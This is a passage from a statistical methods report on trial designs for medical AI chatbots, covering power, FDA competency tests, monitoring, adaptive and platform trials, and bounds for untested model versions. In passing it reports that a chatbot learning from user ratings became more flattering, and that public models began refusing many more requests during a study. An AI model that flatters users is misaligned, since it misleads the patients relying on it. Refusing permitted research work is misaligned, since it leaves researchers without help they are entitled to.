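For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which here means an odds ratio of e^(−2.8 × 0.172), or 0.62. The trial could reliably detect only a cut of about 38% in the odds of failure, which would lower the failure rate from roughly 2.0% to 1.25%. If the true odds ratio was 0.77, the trial had about a one in three chance of finding a significant benefit. Detecting that effect with 80% power would have required about 33,000 patients and a matching increase in officers.

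Some of the lost precision comes from randomising officers rather than individual patients. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the published interval is about 19% wider than it would be in a simple comparison of patients whose results were independent. This is equivalent to losing about 30% of the sample. Randomising patients would have given a more precise estimate, but officers who had learned from the model would then have treated control patients differently.

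The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest, which is fair in absolute terms. If treatment fails in 20 in 1,000 patients without the model, the interval runs from about 9 fewer failures to about 2 more. But 9 fewer would be a reduction of nearly half, and a health ministry might consider that a large benefit from software.

No serious adverse event appeared to be related to the assistance, and an independent review found no warning sign. By the rule of three, no related events among roughly 4,700 patients rules out a rate above about one in 1,600, assuming that reviewers would recognise a related event. Because a clinical officer mediated between the model and every patient, this safety finding doesn't extend to a chatbot that patients use alone.

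Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears, but too short for a better plan for diabetes or high blood pressure to prevent a stroke. Most people who visit a primary care clinic also recover within two weeks whatever the plan, so a better plan could improve the two-week outcome for only a minority of them.

A model can improve treatment plans without a trial detecting a change in outcomes. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that treatment fails in 4% of patients with a poor plan and 1.5% of those with a good one, and that one plan in five is poor. The overall failure rate is then 2.0%. If a model cuts the share of poor plans from 20% to 15%, the failure rate falls to 1.875%. The model has eliminated a quarter of the poor plans, and patients whose plans improved are better off on average, but the overall failure rate has fallen by only an eighth of a percentage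 point. A trial like the Kenyan one would need about half a million patients to detect that difference.

The trial shows that nobody can assume better plans bring a large clinical benefit, though it does not prove they are useless. The mixed results of the Nigerian trial described earlier fit the same pattern.

To establish a competency score as a surrogate for patient outcomes, researchers would need a set of randomised trials of different systems, each measuring both the score and the outcome. They could then check whether the systems that raise scores most also help patients most. Two or three trials are not enough to establish that relationship. Even a well-established relationship might not hold for a new model, for example one that earns a higher safety score by sending more people to hospital.

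But competency tests would often replace something weaker than a trial. FDA clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better clinical outcomes, according to a report quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*. Medical Device Network reports that developers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, and that FDA has acknowledged these methods are not designed to predict behaviour in real use. The ten elements followed by clinical confirmation would improve on that practice. They are not a substitute for a randomised trial for a device high on the risk grid, whose effect depends on how patients respond to it.

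### Who sets the pass mark

A competency test also needs a pass mark. Lenz criticises FDA for discussing how to test devices without explaining where the acceptance criteria should come from. Under existing rules, a manufacturer derives them from its design requirements, which state what the device must do. FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary and whose model may keep changing. Lenz reasonably suggests that this question should come before the discussion of risk and testing.

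For outputs with no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a consensus of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. If the median doctor chooses the right level of care in 75% of written cases and a chatbot does so in 76%, the chatbot passes. It may well help people who would otherwise have used a search engine, but people who use it instead of phoning a doctor who gets 85% right will be worse off. The right comparison depends on what the device replaces, as the right control group does in a trial.

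If a device must pass all ten elements, a sound device with a 95% chance of passing each will pass the whole exam only about 60% of the time, assuming the results are independent. If developers may average the scores instead, a high communication score can offset missed emergencies. Setting a separate minimum for each safety element, with enough cases to measure it precisely, would reduce both problems.

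According to RAPS's *GenAI*, FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. The Chamber of Commerce rejects the idea of general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a general label could suggest human-like ability. The Chamber is right about the wording, since passing a test supports a claim about the tasks in it. But users will give a device that accepts any message tasks that nobody listed, which is why FDA turned to the comparison with doctors.

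Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. A device cannot be held personally accountable for mistakes as a licensed doctor can, so a licensing scheme for devices has to name someone who can. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes some legal experts' doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

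### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmark regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The arrangement could include a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests for them.

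Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before release measures one version in one population, while monitoring follows the device patients are using and can reveal failures nobody predicted. The firm has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals and proposed a similar exchange to FDA in 2024, but its argument about versions is still strong.

Lenz is more doubtful that the exchange will happen. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Monitoring requirements may also need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reported that when FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements.

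Monitoring can also be slow to detect harm. Suppose a group of clinics normally has a 2.0% treatment failure rate, as in the Kenyan control group, and a fault in the model raises it to 2.5%. Even if the clinics know their normal rate exactly, they need about 6,600 patients to have 80% power to detect the rise. Enrolling that many patients would take eight weeks at the Kenyan trial's pace, and the fault would cause about 33 extra treatment failures in that time. An outbreak of severe infections could also produce the same rise without any fault in the model. Reviewing conversations or repeating the benchmark is faster, but the developer would again be relying on surrogates.

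The FDA is already testing a related exchange for digital health devices. Its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), announced in December 2025, lets selected companies offer certain devices before authorisation while they collect and report data from real use. It covers chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, long-term pain and depression, and works alongside a Medicare programme that ties payment to patients' results.

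Such data can reveal technical faults, show who stops using a device, and supply real messages for future tests. They do not show that the device works unless there is a comparison group. Someone whose blood pressure averages 140 might join after a reading of 150, and the next reading will on average be ten points lower even without treatment. A company with more applicants than places could avoid this by choosing at random who starts now and who starts in six months, then comparing the two groups over those six months.

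## Trial designs that allow the system to change

Researchers who expect a model to change during their trial can either freeze the system or plan for the changes. If they freeze it, the meaning of the result stays clear, but the result may become outdated. Updating the system keeps the trial current but makes it harder to say what was tested.

### Freezing or updating

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. They identified nine methodological problems and classed only one, keeping the treatment the same until the study ends, as specific to language models. One interviewee's team had planned an experiment around public models that could run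 code and install software tools. The models then began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot.

According to Paskov and colleagues, an update that reaches everyone at once can leave the comparison between groups valid, although the trial then estimates the effect of a changing system. They consider participants using different versions at the same time a greater threat. But under VanderWeele and Hernan's result, comparing those participants with the control group still gives a valid estimate of the average effect across the versions. The warning about simultaneous versions therefore matters most to researchers who want the effect of one particular version.

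Some proposed remedies depend on suppliers, who could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study or give researchers secure access to old snapshots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends pinning the version.

But a frozen system can go out of date quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of an eight-week trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. Four frontier models came out during the trial. The account therefore proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards after a worrying result.

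Freezing the model is the better choice for the advice chatbot because each person has one conversation, recruitment takes about 60 days, and the result would be only a few months old when published. A year-long trial of a chatbot for people with diabetes might still be running when its model snapshot is retired, so the researchers would need a design that allows the model to change.

### Repeated looks at the data

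An adaptive trial can change its design in response to the results so far, following rules written in advance. It might stop early, drop a treatment that is doing badly, or recruit more people than first intended. These decisions require looking at the data before the trial ends, and each look adds another chance of a false positive.

Suppose the advice chatbot has no effect. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting otherwise. If the researchers test five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the chance rises to about 14%. (Five independent tests would give 23%, but each look here includes the data from the previous ones.)

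A stopping boundary corrects this by requiring stronger evidence at some or all of the looks. The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict at first and ends close to the usual 1.96. The table gives the thresholds in standard errors.

| Share of participants with results | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
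| 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall chance of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

A trial that needs 600 people per group with a single test would need up to about 740 with the Pocock boundary and 617 with O'Brien–Fleming. Either trial may finish much sooner if the effect is large. Results from trials that stop early tend to be exaggerated, because a lucky run of results makes stopping more likely. At the first O'Brien–Fleming look, with about 123 people per group, the chatbot would have to lead by about 29 percentage points for the trial to stop.

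These boundaries are for a planned series of looks. Researchers who want to check after every participant can use an always-valid confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true effect. The e-values described earlier for monitoring a model can produce one. The analyst keeps a running e-value against each possible size of effect, and the interval contains the sizes whose e-value is still below 20. In one common version, for large samples, the interval after n participants extends on either side of the estimate by

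SE × √[(1 + ρ/n) ln((1 + n/ρ)/α²)]

where SE is the standard error at that point, α is 0.05, and ρ is a number chosen beforehand that determines when the sequence is most efficient. If ρ is one eighth of the planned sample, the final interval extends 3.04 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. With 600 people per group, that is about 8.7 percentage points instead of 5.6. Keeping 80% power could take up to 1.9 times as many participants, so the freedom to look at any time is expensive.

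### What the rules on adaptive trials cover

FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials covers drugs and biological products, and separate guidance from 2016 covers adaptive studies of medical devices. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes the 2019 guidance as advice on designing, running and reporting adaptive trials. The 2019 guidance allows researchers to stop early, revise the sample size, add or drop treatment groups, change the share of participants assigned to each group, or narrow the population, provided they plan the change in advance and control the error rate.

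The International Council for Harmonisation's (ICH) draft E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), would harmonise the rules internationally. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft requires control of false positives, appropriate estimates of the effect, and protection of the trial's integrity. ICH endorsed it for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and the European comment period ended on 30 November 2025. Comments published by the European Medicines Agency include a request to recognise platform trials explicitly. Sponsors should check whether ICH has adopted a final version before relying on the draft's wording.

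Neither document makes silent updates acceptable. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data accumulating in the trial. A supplier's silent update is neither planned by the researchers nor based on their data. The same is usually true of an announced upgrade, although the protocol can state in advance how the researchers will respond to one.

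Stopping boundaries keep the false positive rate at 5% if no version of the chatbot has any effect, whatever changes the supplier makes. But they don't ensure that the version in use when the trial stops is effective. If the supplier replaces an effective version with a useless one shortly before the third look, the trial may still stop and report success, because most of its data come from the old version.

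Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that researchers could retrain an algorithm partway through a trial to remove a bias. Unlike stopping a trial early, retraining creates a new treatment, even when it is planned, so it is clearer to add the retrained model as a separate treatment group. Developers may be tempted to adjust the product if they see interim results. Mohr and colleagues suggest withholding the control group's data from developers, so that they can see how people are using the product but not whether it works better than usual care.

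### Platform trials

A platform trial compares several treatments with a shared control group, and treatments can enter and leave while it runs. For the advice chatbot, each model version could be one treatment group. The trial would estimate each version's effect compared with usual care, among people recruited while that version was in the trial.

Restricting the comparison to people recruited at the same time is essential. Suppose 50% of controls choose the right level of care in the first half of a trial and 60% in the second. A new version joins at the start of the second half, and 65% of its users choose correctly.

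| | First half | Second half | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| New version | Not yet in the trial | 65% | 65% |

The new version adds 5 points compared with concurrent controls. Compared with all controls, it appears to add 10, but half of that comes from the improvement in usual care. With 600 controls in each half and 600 users of the new version, the correct 5-point difference is 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is not statistically significant, while the incorrect 10-point difference is 4.1 standard errors from zero. Including the old controls biases the estimate and makes it look more precise.

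Usual care could plausibly improve this much if search engines add better AI summaries or the public gets better at using AI. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues expected the same people to perform differently six months later for that reason. Medical practice also changes, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, which received a new international definition in 2016. In a trial running at that time, both usual care and the definition of the outcome would have changed.

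Sharing a control group reduces the number of participants only when the versions' testing periods overlap. Three versions tested at the same time need four groups of 600, or 2,400 people, whereas three separate trials would need 3,600. Versions tested one after another each need their own 600 concurrent controls, so the total is still 3,600. Testing three versions also gives three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among them raises the group size to about 800, or 3,200 people in total. This correction matters most if the company plans to advertise whichever version does best.

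METR reports that the biology trial cost $1.9 million, that most of the costs were fixed, and that adding another model would have been straightforward. It also mentions a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear, which would amount to a platform trial. But such a trial still needs new participants for each new model, and the main objection to platform trials is that a version may become unavailable before enough people have tried it. At 20 recruits a day, filling two groups of 600 takes 60 days, and four groups take 120.

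### Analysis by version period

Suppliers often replace the model for everyone at once, so the old and new versions never run side by side. If researchers keep randomising people to the AI and control groups, they can analyse each version's period separately, with one estimand per version. They can also report an average effect weighted by the number of participants in each period.

Splitting the trial by version makes each estimate less precise. With 600 people per group and two equal periods, the standard error is 2.9 points for the whole trial, 4.0 for each version, and 5.7 for the difference between the two versions' effects. If version A adds 8 points and version B adds 2, the trial has only about an 18% chance of showing that their effects differ. Estimating each version's effect as precisely as the whole-trial effect takes twice as many participants, and estimating the difference that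 precisely takes four times as many.

Small trials have too few participants to split by period. A study of 110 people, the median size in the interviews, would have about 27 people per group in each of two periods. Mohr and colleagues recommend releasing small improvements together as numbered versions, which reduces the number of periods. They also note that data on how people use an app often show the effect of a change more clearly than health outcomes. But a new version can increase use without improving health, and users recruited later may differ from earlier ones.

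A gradual release can provide a direct comparison between the old and new versions. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in stages anyway and could work with academics to learn from this. If the company chooses at random who gets the new version first, the release is an experiment. If paying customers get it first, the two groups may differ in other ways. Even a randomised release cannot show whether either version is better than usual care.

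### Randomising the same person many times

A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns treatment to each participant repeatedly, often every day. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot to help them take their medicine. Each morning for 60 days, the software randomises whether each person gets a personalised message, then records whether they take their medicine that day. The trial estimates the average short-term effect of sending a message, given the rest of the product.

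This design can provide a lot of information from few people. If they take the medicine on about 70% of days and the effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between people, then

SE² = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3/(100 × 60) + 0.05²/100

which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. A trial in which each person was randomised once and contributed one day's outcome would need about 5,000 people for the same precision. A model update during the 60 days affects days with and without messages alike, so the comparison remains fair, although the result is then an average over the two versions.

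The main objection is that the design measures only short-term effects of part of the product. A helpful message on Monday may still affect the user on Tuesday, even if no message is assigned that day. With a language model, Monday's message may also become part of Tuesday's input and affect the model's output. Researchers can clear the conversation history each day, but then they are testing a chatbot that doesn't remember previous days. They also can't learn whether having the chatbot is better than not having it, since every participant has it.

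Participants can also influence which occasions enter the experiment. In a related design, METR randomises whether software developers may use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on these tasks, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's benefit for these developers.

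Mohr and colleagues describe a related method, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises people again depending on how they have responded. For example, someone who has ignored an app for two weeks might start to receive daily reminders, and then fewer reminders once they begin using the app. Researchers use a SMART to find the best sequence of treatments, whereas a micro-randomised trial usually estimates the immediate effect of one component.

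### Continuous evaluation

*Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013), by Mohr and other researchers, had earlier proposed CEEBIT, a method that keeps comparing products after release. An organisation offers several apps, or several versions of one, and collects outcomes from their users. It removes those with worse outcomes and can add new ones at any time. According to *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, the rules for who can take part and how the system assigns participants can also change as results come in.

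The estimand is the difference in outcomes between the versions available at the time. A health service that only wants to choose between two versions can accept weaker evidence than a regulator would need. For local decisions within a trial, Mohr and colleagues suggest a threshold of p < 0.50 instead of 0.05. A comparison that needs 600 people per version at the usual threshold then needs about 175. If the versions are equally good, the service will declare one better about half the time, but patients lose nothing by getting either. The result can't support a general claim that the chosen version is better.

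A more serious objection is that the best of five versions may be no better than usual care. CEEBIT can keep replacing poor chatbots with slightly better ones without revealing that patients would do better with a search engine. The organisation can check for this by randomly assigning some people to usual care throughout.

Sending more people to the version that appears to be winning can also create a false difference between versions if success rates change during the trial. Suppose two versions are equally good, and the success rate with both rises from 50% in the first period to 60% in the second, with 600 people in each period. In the first period, the trial assigns 300 people to each version. Version A is slightly ahead by chance, so in the second period the trial assigns 480 people to A and 120 to B. Over the whole trial, A succeeds 56.2% of the time and B 52.9%, because more of A's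 users came from the second period. Comparing the versions within each period removes the false difference.

### Dynamic deployment

Rosenthal and colleagues propose letting the system learn while it is in use, which they call dynamic deployment. Training, monitoring and clinical validation continue together. The system under study includes the model, its users, the interface and the process for updating it. The developers or the software use patients' outcomes, user feedback and experts' reviews to improve the system by changing the prompt, the safeguards, the model's weights or the users' training. A frozen system is the special case in which none of this feedback is used.

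A randomised trial can assign one group to a system that keeps learning. The trial then estimates the effect of adopting the whole learning system, compared with usual care, at the participating sites over the trial period. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to separate each part's contribution, since patients' outcomes depend on the whole. This is reasonable for a hospital that intends to keep the same learning process, but it doesn't help one that wants to buy the latest version and use it without further updates.

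Learning during the trial also dilutes the measured effect. If the benefit grows steadily from 0 to 8 percentage points, the average is 4. Detecting 4 points takes about four times as many participants as detecting 8, or roughly 2,400 per group instead of 600.

When a system learns from the people who use it, one patient's reaction can change the reply that a later patient gets. This breaks the assumption that people's outcomes don't depend on the treatment of others. Researchers who run a trial in one hospital observe only one course of learning, however many patients they enrol. To find out how much results vary from one course of learning to another, they would have to randomise many hospitals, each with a system that learns separately.

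The strongest reason for caution is that a system can learn the wrong lesson. Fosset and colleagues describe an algorithm that warns doctors about sepsis. The doctors treat high-risk patients earlier, and more of them survive. If the developers retrain the algorithm on these patients' outcomes without accounting for the treatment, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop warning about them. A chatbot that learns from user ratings could become more flattering, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

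Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and fully autonomous systems. They also note that hospitals often can't retrain commercial models because suppliers don't allow changes to the weights. As a precedent, they cite early drug trials in which each patient's results update a statistical model used to assign the next patient. This precedent supports adaptive assignment better than it supports a treatment that changes, because the drug in those trials stays the same.

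Dynamic deployment can also run without a control group, but it is then a form of monitoring, with the limits described earlier.

### Designs that researchers have used

Trials of generative systems have mostly used simpler designs. Of the 16 studies discussed in interviews by Paskov and colleagues, 15 were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control condition. Bean and colleagues tested three models against a shared control group, as in a platform trial, but did not add or drop models during the study. The Google study randomised people to different system prompts on one model. METR's study of developers is the closest of these to a micro-randomised trial, but it randomised tasks rather than moments in a day.

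The designs that allow the most change have been tested less with language models. CEEBIT dates from 2013 and was written for apps and websites, and the continuous trial in METR's account is only a suggestion. Rosenthal and colleagues propose dynamic deployment, but their precedents come from drug trials. Fosset and colleagues recommend adaptive platform designs for software that predicts risks, but say that their framework is insufficient for language models, partly because variable text makes the treatment hard to specify in a protocol. Defining the treatment as the configured system resolves much of that difficulty, but does not address changes to the system itself.

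Commercial experiments are far more common than clinical ones. Cinelli and colleagues write that large technology companies run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year to improve their products, so these companies already have the software to randomise users and compare versions continuously. A health service would also need the companies to include a group that gets usual care and to track what happens to patients after the conversation ends.

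## Inferring the effect of a version that was never tried

With all the designs described so far, researchers can estimate a version's effect only after people have used it. If the supplier replaces the model a month after the trial ends, a health service has to decide about the new version using evidence about the old one. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) describes a method that uses data from the finished trial to calculate lower and upper limits on how well patients would do with the new model. The limits can be close together or too far apart to be useful, depending on how similar the two models are.

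### From a model's output to a patient's outcome

Chen and Oberst have in mind software that assists professionals, such as an alarm that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In the trial, each hospital gets one of several models at random, or none. The patient's characteristics, X, go into the model, which produces an output, A, that is always the same for the same input. The outcome Y, such as survival, depends on the patient, the output and the model's overall performance, M, for example its accuracy on a set of test cases. In symbols,

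Y = f(A, X, M, ε)

where ε stands for all other influences.

The equation includes performance, M, because staff learn how far to trust a model. A nurse who hears an alarm for every patient on the ward will soon ignore it, but may act at once on the same alarm from a model that is seldom wrong. Without M, the equation would absurdly imply that researchers could calculate the effect of any future model from a trial in which the alarm always sounds in one group and never in the other, because they would have observed every possible output for every kind of patient.

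In a real trial, many combinations of patient and output never occur. If the trialled model sounds the alarm only for risk scores above 70, nobody learns how staff would respond to an alarm for a patient who scores 60. A new version with a threshold of 50 would sound many such alarms.

### Three assumptions and the limits they give

The method needs three assumptions. The first, performance monotonicity, is that for a given patient and a given output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. A better model may still lead to a worse outcome if it gives a different output. The second is that some output is neutral, such as no alarm, and that staff who receive it act as they would without any model. The control group then shows what happens to patients when a model gives the neutral output. The third is that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and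 1 for survival.

The limits come from comparing the new model's output with the trialled outputs for each kind of patient.

| New model's output for a kind of patient | What the trial reveals about their average outcome |
|---|---|
| Neutral, and some group in the trial also got the neutral output | Its exact value |
| Same as that of a trialled model with equal performance | Its exact value |
| Same as that of a trialled model with worse performance | A lower limit |
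| Same as that of a trialled model with better performance | An upper limit |
| One that no group in the trial got | Nothing |

Where the trial gives no limit, the method uses the lowest or highest possible outcome, then averages over all patients. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow these limits without further assumptions.

Suppose the outcome is whether a treatment succeeds, and a new model of equal performance gives the same output as the trialled one for 80% of patients. In the trial, 70% of those patients had a successful treatment. The other 20% of patients get outputs that never occurred in the trial for people like them, so their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall success rate with the new model is therefore at least

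0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 56%

and at most

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 76%

The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of patients for whom the two models disagree. A larger trial would estimate each limit more precisely but would not narrow the gap. If 60% of patients do well under usual care, the new model could be better or worse than no model. The lower limit would exceed 60% only if the models agreed for more than about 86% of patients.

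The neutral output can narrow the gap between the limits. If the new model gives the neutral output for half of the patients in dispute, and 60% of similar patients in the control group did well, the limits become 62% and 72%. If the new model performs better than the old one and none of the shared outputs is neutral, the limits are 56% and 100%, because the trial cannot show how much the extra trust would help. This wide range is less of a problem for someone deciding whether to install an update, who mostly needs the lower limit.

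### Tests that can refute the assumptions

A trial of two models that differ in performance can test the assumption of performance monotonicity. Researchers compare outcomes among patients for whom both models give the same output. If patients do worse with the better-performing model, the assumption is false. To test the assumption about the neutral output, researchers compare patients for whom neither model raises an alarm. Their outcomes should be equal whichever model they were assigned. The control group can replace one of the models in this test because it never gets an alarm. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models with different outputs in a trial, both to allow these tests and to cover more of what a future model might do.

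Passing the tests is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests compare averages, while the assumptions are about every patient and every future model. The tests also need many patients. With 600 patients per model, a success rate of 70% and models that agree on 80% of patients, a test has 80% power only if the better-performing model lowers the success rate by about seven points.

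### A simulation in which the most accurate model is not the best

Chen and Oberst simulated a trial with 5,000 patients of four equally common kinds, labeled A to D. Kind A patients are the most likely to develop the disease, but alerts help them less, as if staff were already watching them closely. An alert raises their chance of survival by 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for everyone else, plus a small amount that grows with the model's accuracy. The figures below are calculated from the probabilities Chen and Oberst chose, so they contain no sampling error.

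| System | Alerts for | Accuracy | Survival | Limits from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (control) | Nobody | – | 30.0% | – |
| Trialled model 1 | B | 42.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Trialled model 2 | C and D | 37.5% | 56.9% | – |
| New model 1 | B, C and D | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model 2 | A and B | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

A hospital that chose the more accurate of the new models would lose 23 percentage points of survival, because that model sends its alerts for patients who gain little from them. The limits are enough to make the right choice. Even the lower limit for new model 1 is above the survival rate of every group in the trial, so a hospital could adopt it without another trial, subject to a regulator's rules on updates. The limits for new model 2 are wide because no group in the trial received alerts for patients of kind A.

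Chen and Oberst built this simulation so that the assumptions hold. Its results therefore show that the method is useful when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in hospitals.

### When trust in a better model does harm

Performance monotonicity can fail for the advice chatbot. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone with a dangerous headache to rest at home, the advice does more damage when the person has good reason to trust it. Zhang and colleagues, who include Chen and Oberst, now write that the original assumption is likely invalid outside a narrow range of settings. It suits alarms if a false alarm does not harm the individual patient. Their revised assumption is that better performance improves outcomes when the output is correct and worsens them when it is wrong.

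They also assume counterfactual correctness, meaning that for any given patient, a correct output leads to an outcome at least as good as an incorrect one would. This gives limits even for outputs that never occurred in the trial. In the earlier example, suppose the new model is right and the old one wrong for 15% of patients, and that 40% of these patients did well in the trial. Suppose also that the new model is wrong and the old one right for another 5%, of whom 80% did well. The new model's success rate would then be at least 40% in the first group and at most 80% in the second, so the limits on its overall success rate narrow from 56% and 76% to 62% and 75%.

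Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on records of defendants whose judges saw computer-generated risk scores before setting bail. In one experiment, the trialled system issued alerts for 28.1% of defendants and the new one for 80.2%. On an outcome scale from 0 to 1, the limits were 0.70 apart with the original method and 0.33 apart with the revised one. The revised limits were narrower in all five experiments and always contained the true value.

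The revised method works best when researchers can later learn the correct output for every participant, as hospitals often can with a diagnosis. For the advice chatbot, a panel of doctors could choose the level of care that counts as correct. Counterfactual correctness could still fail. A correct but blunt instruction to go to hospital might frighten a patient into doing nothing, while a mistaken suggestion to see the family doctor could lead to a consultation and then a referral.

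### Recruiting only where the versions disagree

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between relying on the old trial and repeating it. In this design, called BRIDGE, researchers reuse the old data on patients whom both the old and new models flag as high-risk, and recruit new patients whom only the new model flags. They then average the effects in the two groups, weighted by group size, to get the overall effect.

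How much this saves depends on how often successive models agree, which was measured for several real models. Mirai predicts breast cancer from mammograms. Of the 5% of examinations that Mirai rated riskiest, its predecessor also flagged 46.6%, but an older model trained to assess breast density flagged only 2.5%. For two sepsis models that differed only in their inputs, the overlap was 64.8%.

Limits alone can be too wide to be useful. Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial in which women flagged by Mirai get an extra MRI scan, which they assumed would cut the rate of advanced cancer from 2% to 1.4%. With no data on scanning the 53.4% of women whom only Mirai flags, the limits on their outcomes would be about 53 percentage points apart, while the assumed benefit is only 0.6 points. BRIDGE avoids this problem by recruiting those women. It would reuse 9,503 of the 20,392 patient records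 the trial needs and save about $2.85 million in scans.

In exchange, BRIDGE requires a stronger assumption than Chen and Oberst's. It assumes that patients who get the same output have the same outcomes whichever model produced it, which makes no allowance for differences in how much people trust each model. The patients, the care and the definition of the outcome must also match across the two trials. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that reduces the risk of breast cancer. If more high-risk women take it now than during the old trial, the old records will overstate how many high-risk women now develop cancer. Chen and Oberst's limits have the same weakness, because they also use outcomes from the old trial.

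### Applying the limits to free text

Chen and Oberst wrote for models with a short list of possible outputs. This report extends their reasoning to chatbots, both here and in the discussion of reweighting the advice chatbot's trial, and that analysis is not one of their findings.

Even if each token in two 500-token replies had a 99% chance of matching, the replies would be identical less than 1% of the time. With no matching outputs, the limits are 0 and 100%. This would be true even if the "new" version were the old one run again, so a method that requires exact matches can't apply a chatbot's result to the same chatbot.

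Researchers can restore some agreement between versions by grouping replies by meaning, for instance by the level of care they recommend. If the new version recommends the same level as the old one for 80% of messages, the earlier arithmetic applies again, provided that all replies in a group have the same effect on the patient (the treatment variation irrelevance condition described earlier). Finer groups make this assumption more believable but reduce agreement. If replies must also match on three other features, such as whether they give a deadline, and each feature matches independently 90% of the time, agreement falls from 80% to 58%.

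The method is harder to apply to conversations because it requires running the new model on inputs from the old trial, where a patient's second message answers the old model's first reply. If the new version asks about neck stiffness and the old one didn't, the stored transcripts won't contain the patient's answer. Researchers can compare the versions fairly on opening messages, or on products that take one completed form and return one recommendation.

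### Reweighting old outcomes

Random sampling helps because the same message can produce different replies, so a trial of a chatbot records outcomes for replies that a deterministic model would never have given. If the new version gives the same replies in different proportions, researchers can estimate its effect by giving more weight to participants who received replies that the new version is more likely to give than the old one. Each participant's weight is the new version's probability of giving the reply that participant received, divided by the old version's probability of giving it.

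For example, the trial of the advice chatbot could help predict the effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. As calculated earlier, this change raises the probability of "today" from 60% to 78%, and lowers that of "soon" from 30% to 20% and that of "if it gets worse" from 10% to 2%. Suppose that 80%, 50% and 20% of the people who got these three replies chose the right level of care, which makes the trial's overall rate 65%. Weighting each person's result by the new probability of their reply divided by the old one (about 1.3, 0.65 and 0.22 for the three replies) gives an estimate of 73% for the lower temperature.

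This works because only one word differs. For a whole reply, the weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Even an average ratio of 1.01 per token compounds to 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, over 500 tokens. The usual measure of the lost information is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each participant's weight. If one participant in a group of 600 has a weight of 145 and the others have a weight of 1, the group provides about as much information as 26 equally weighted people.

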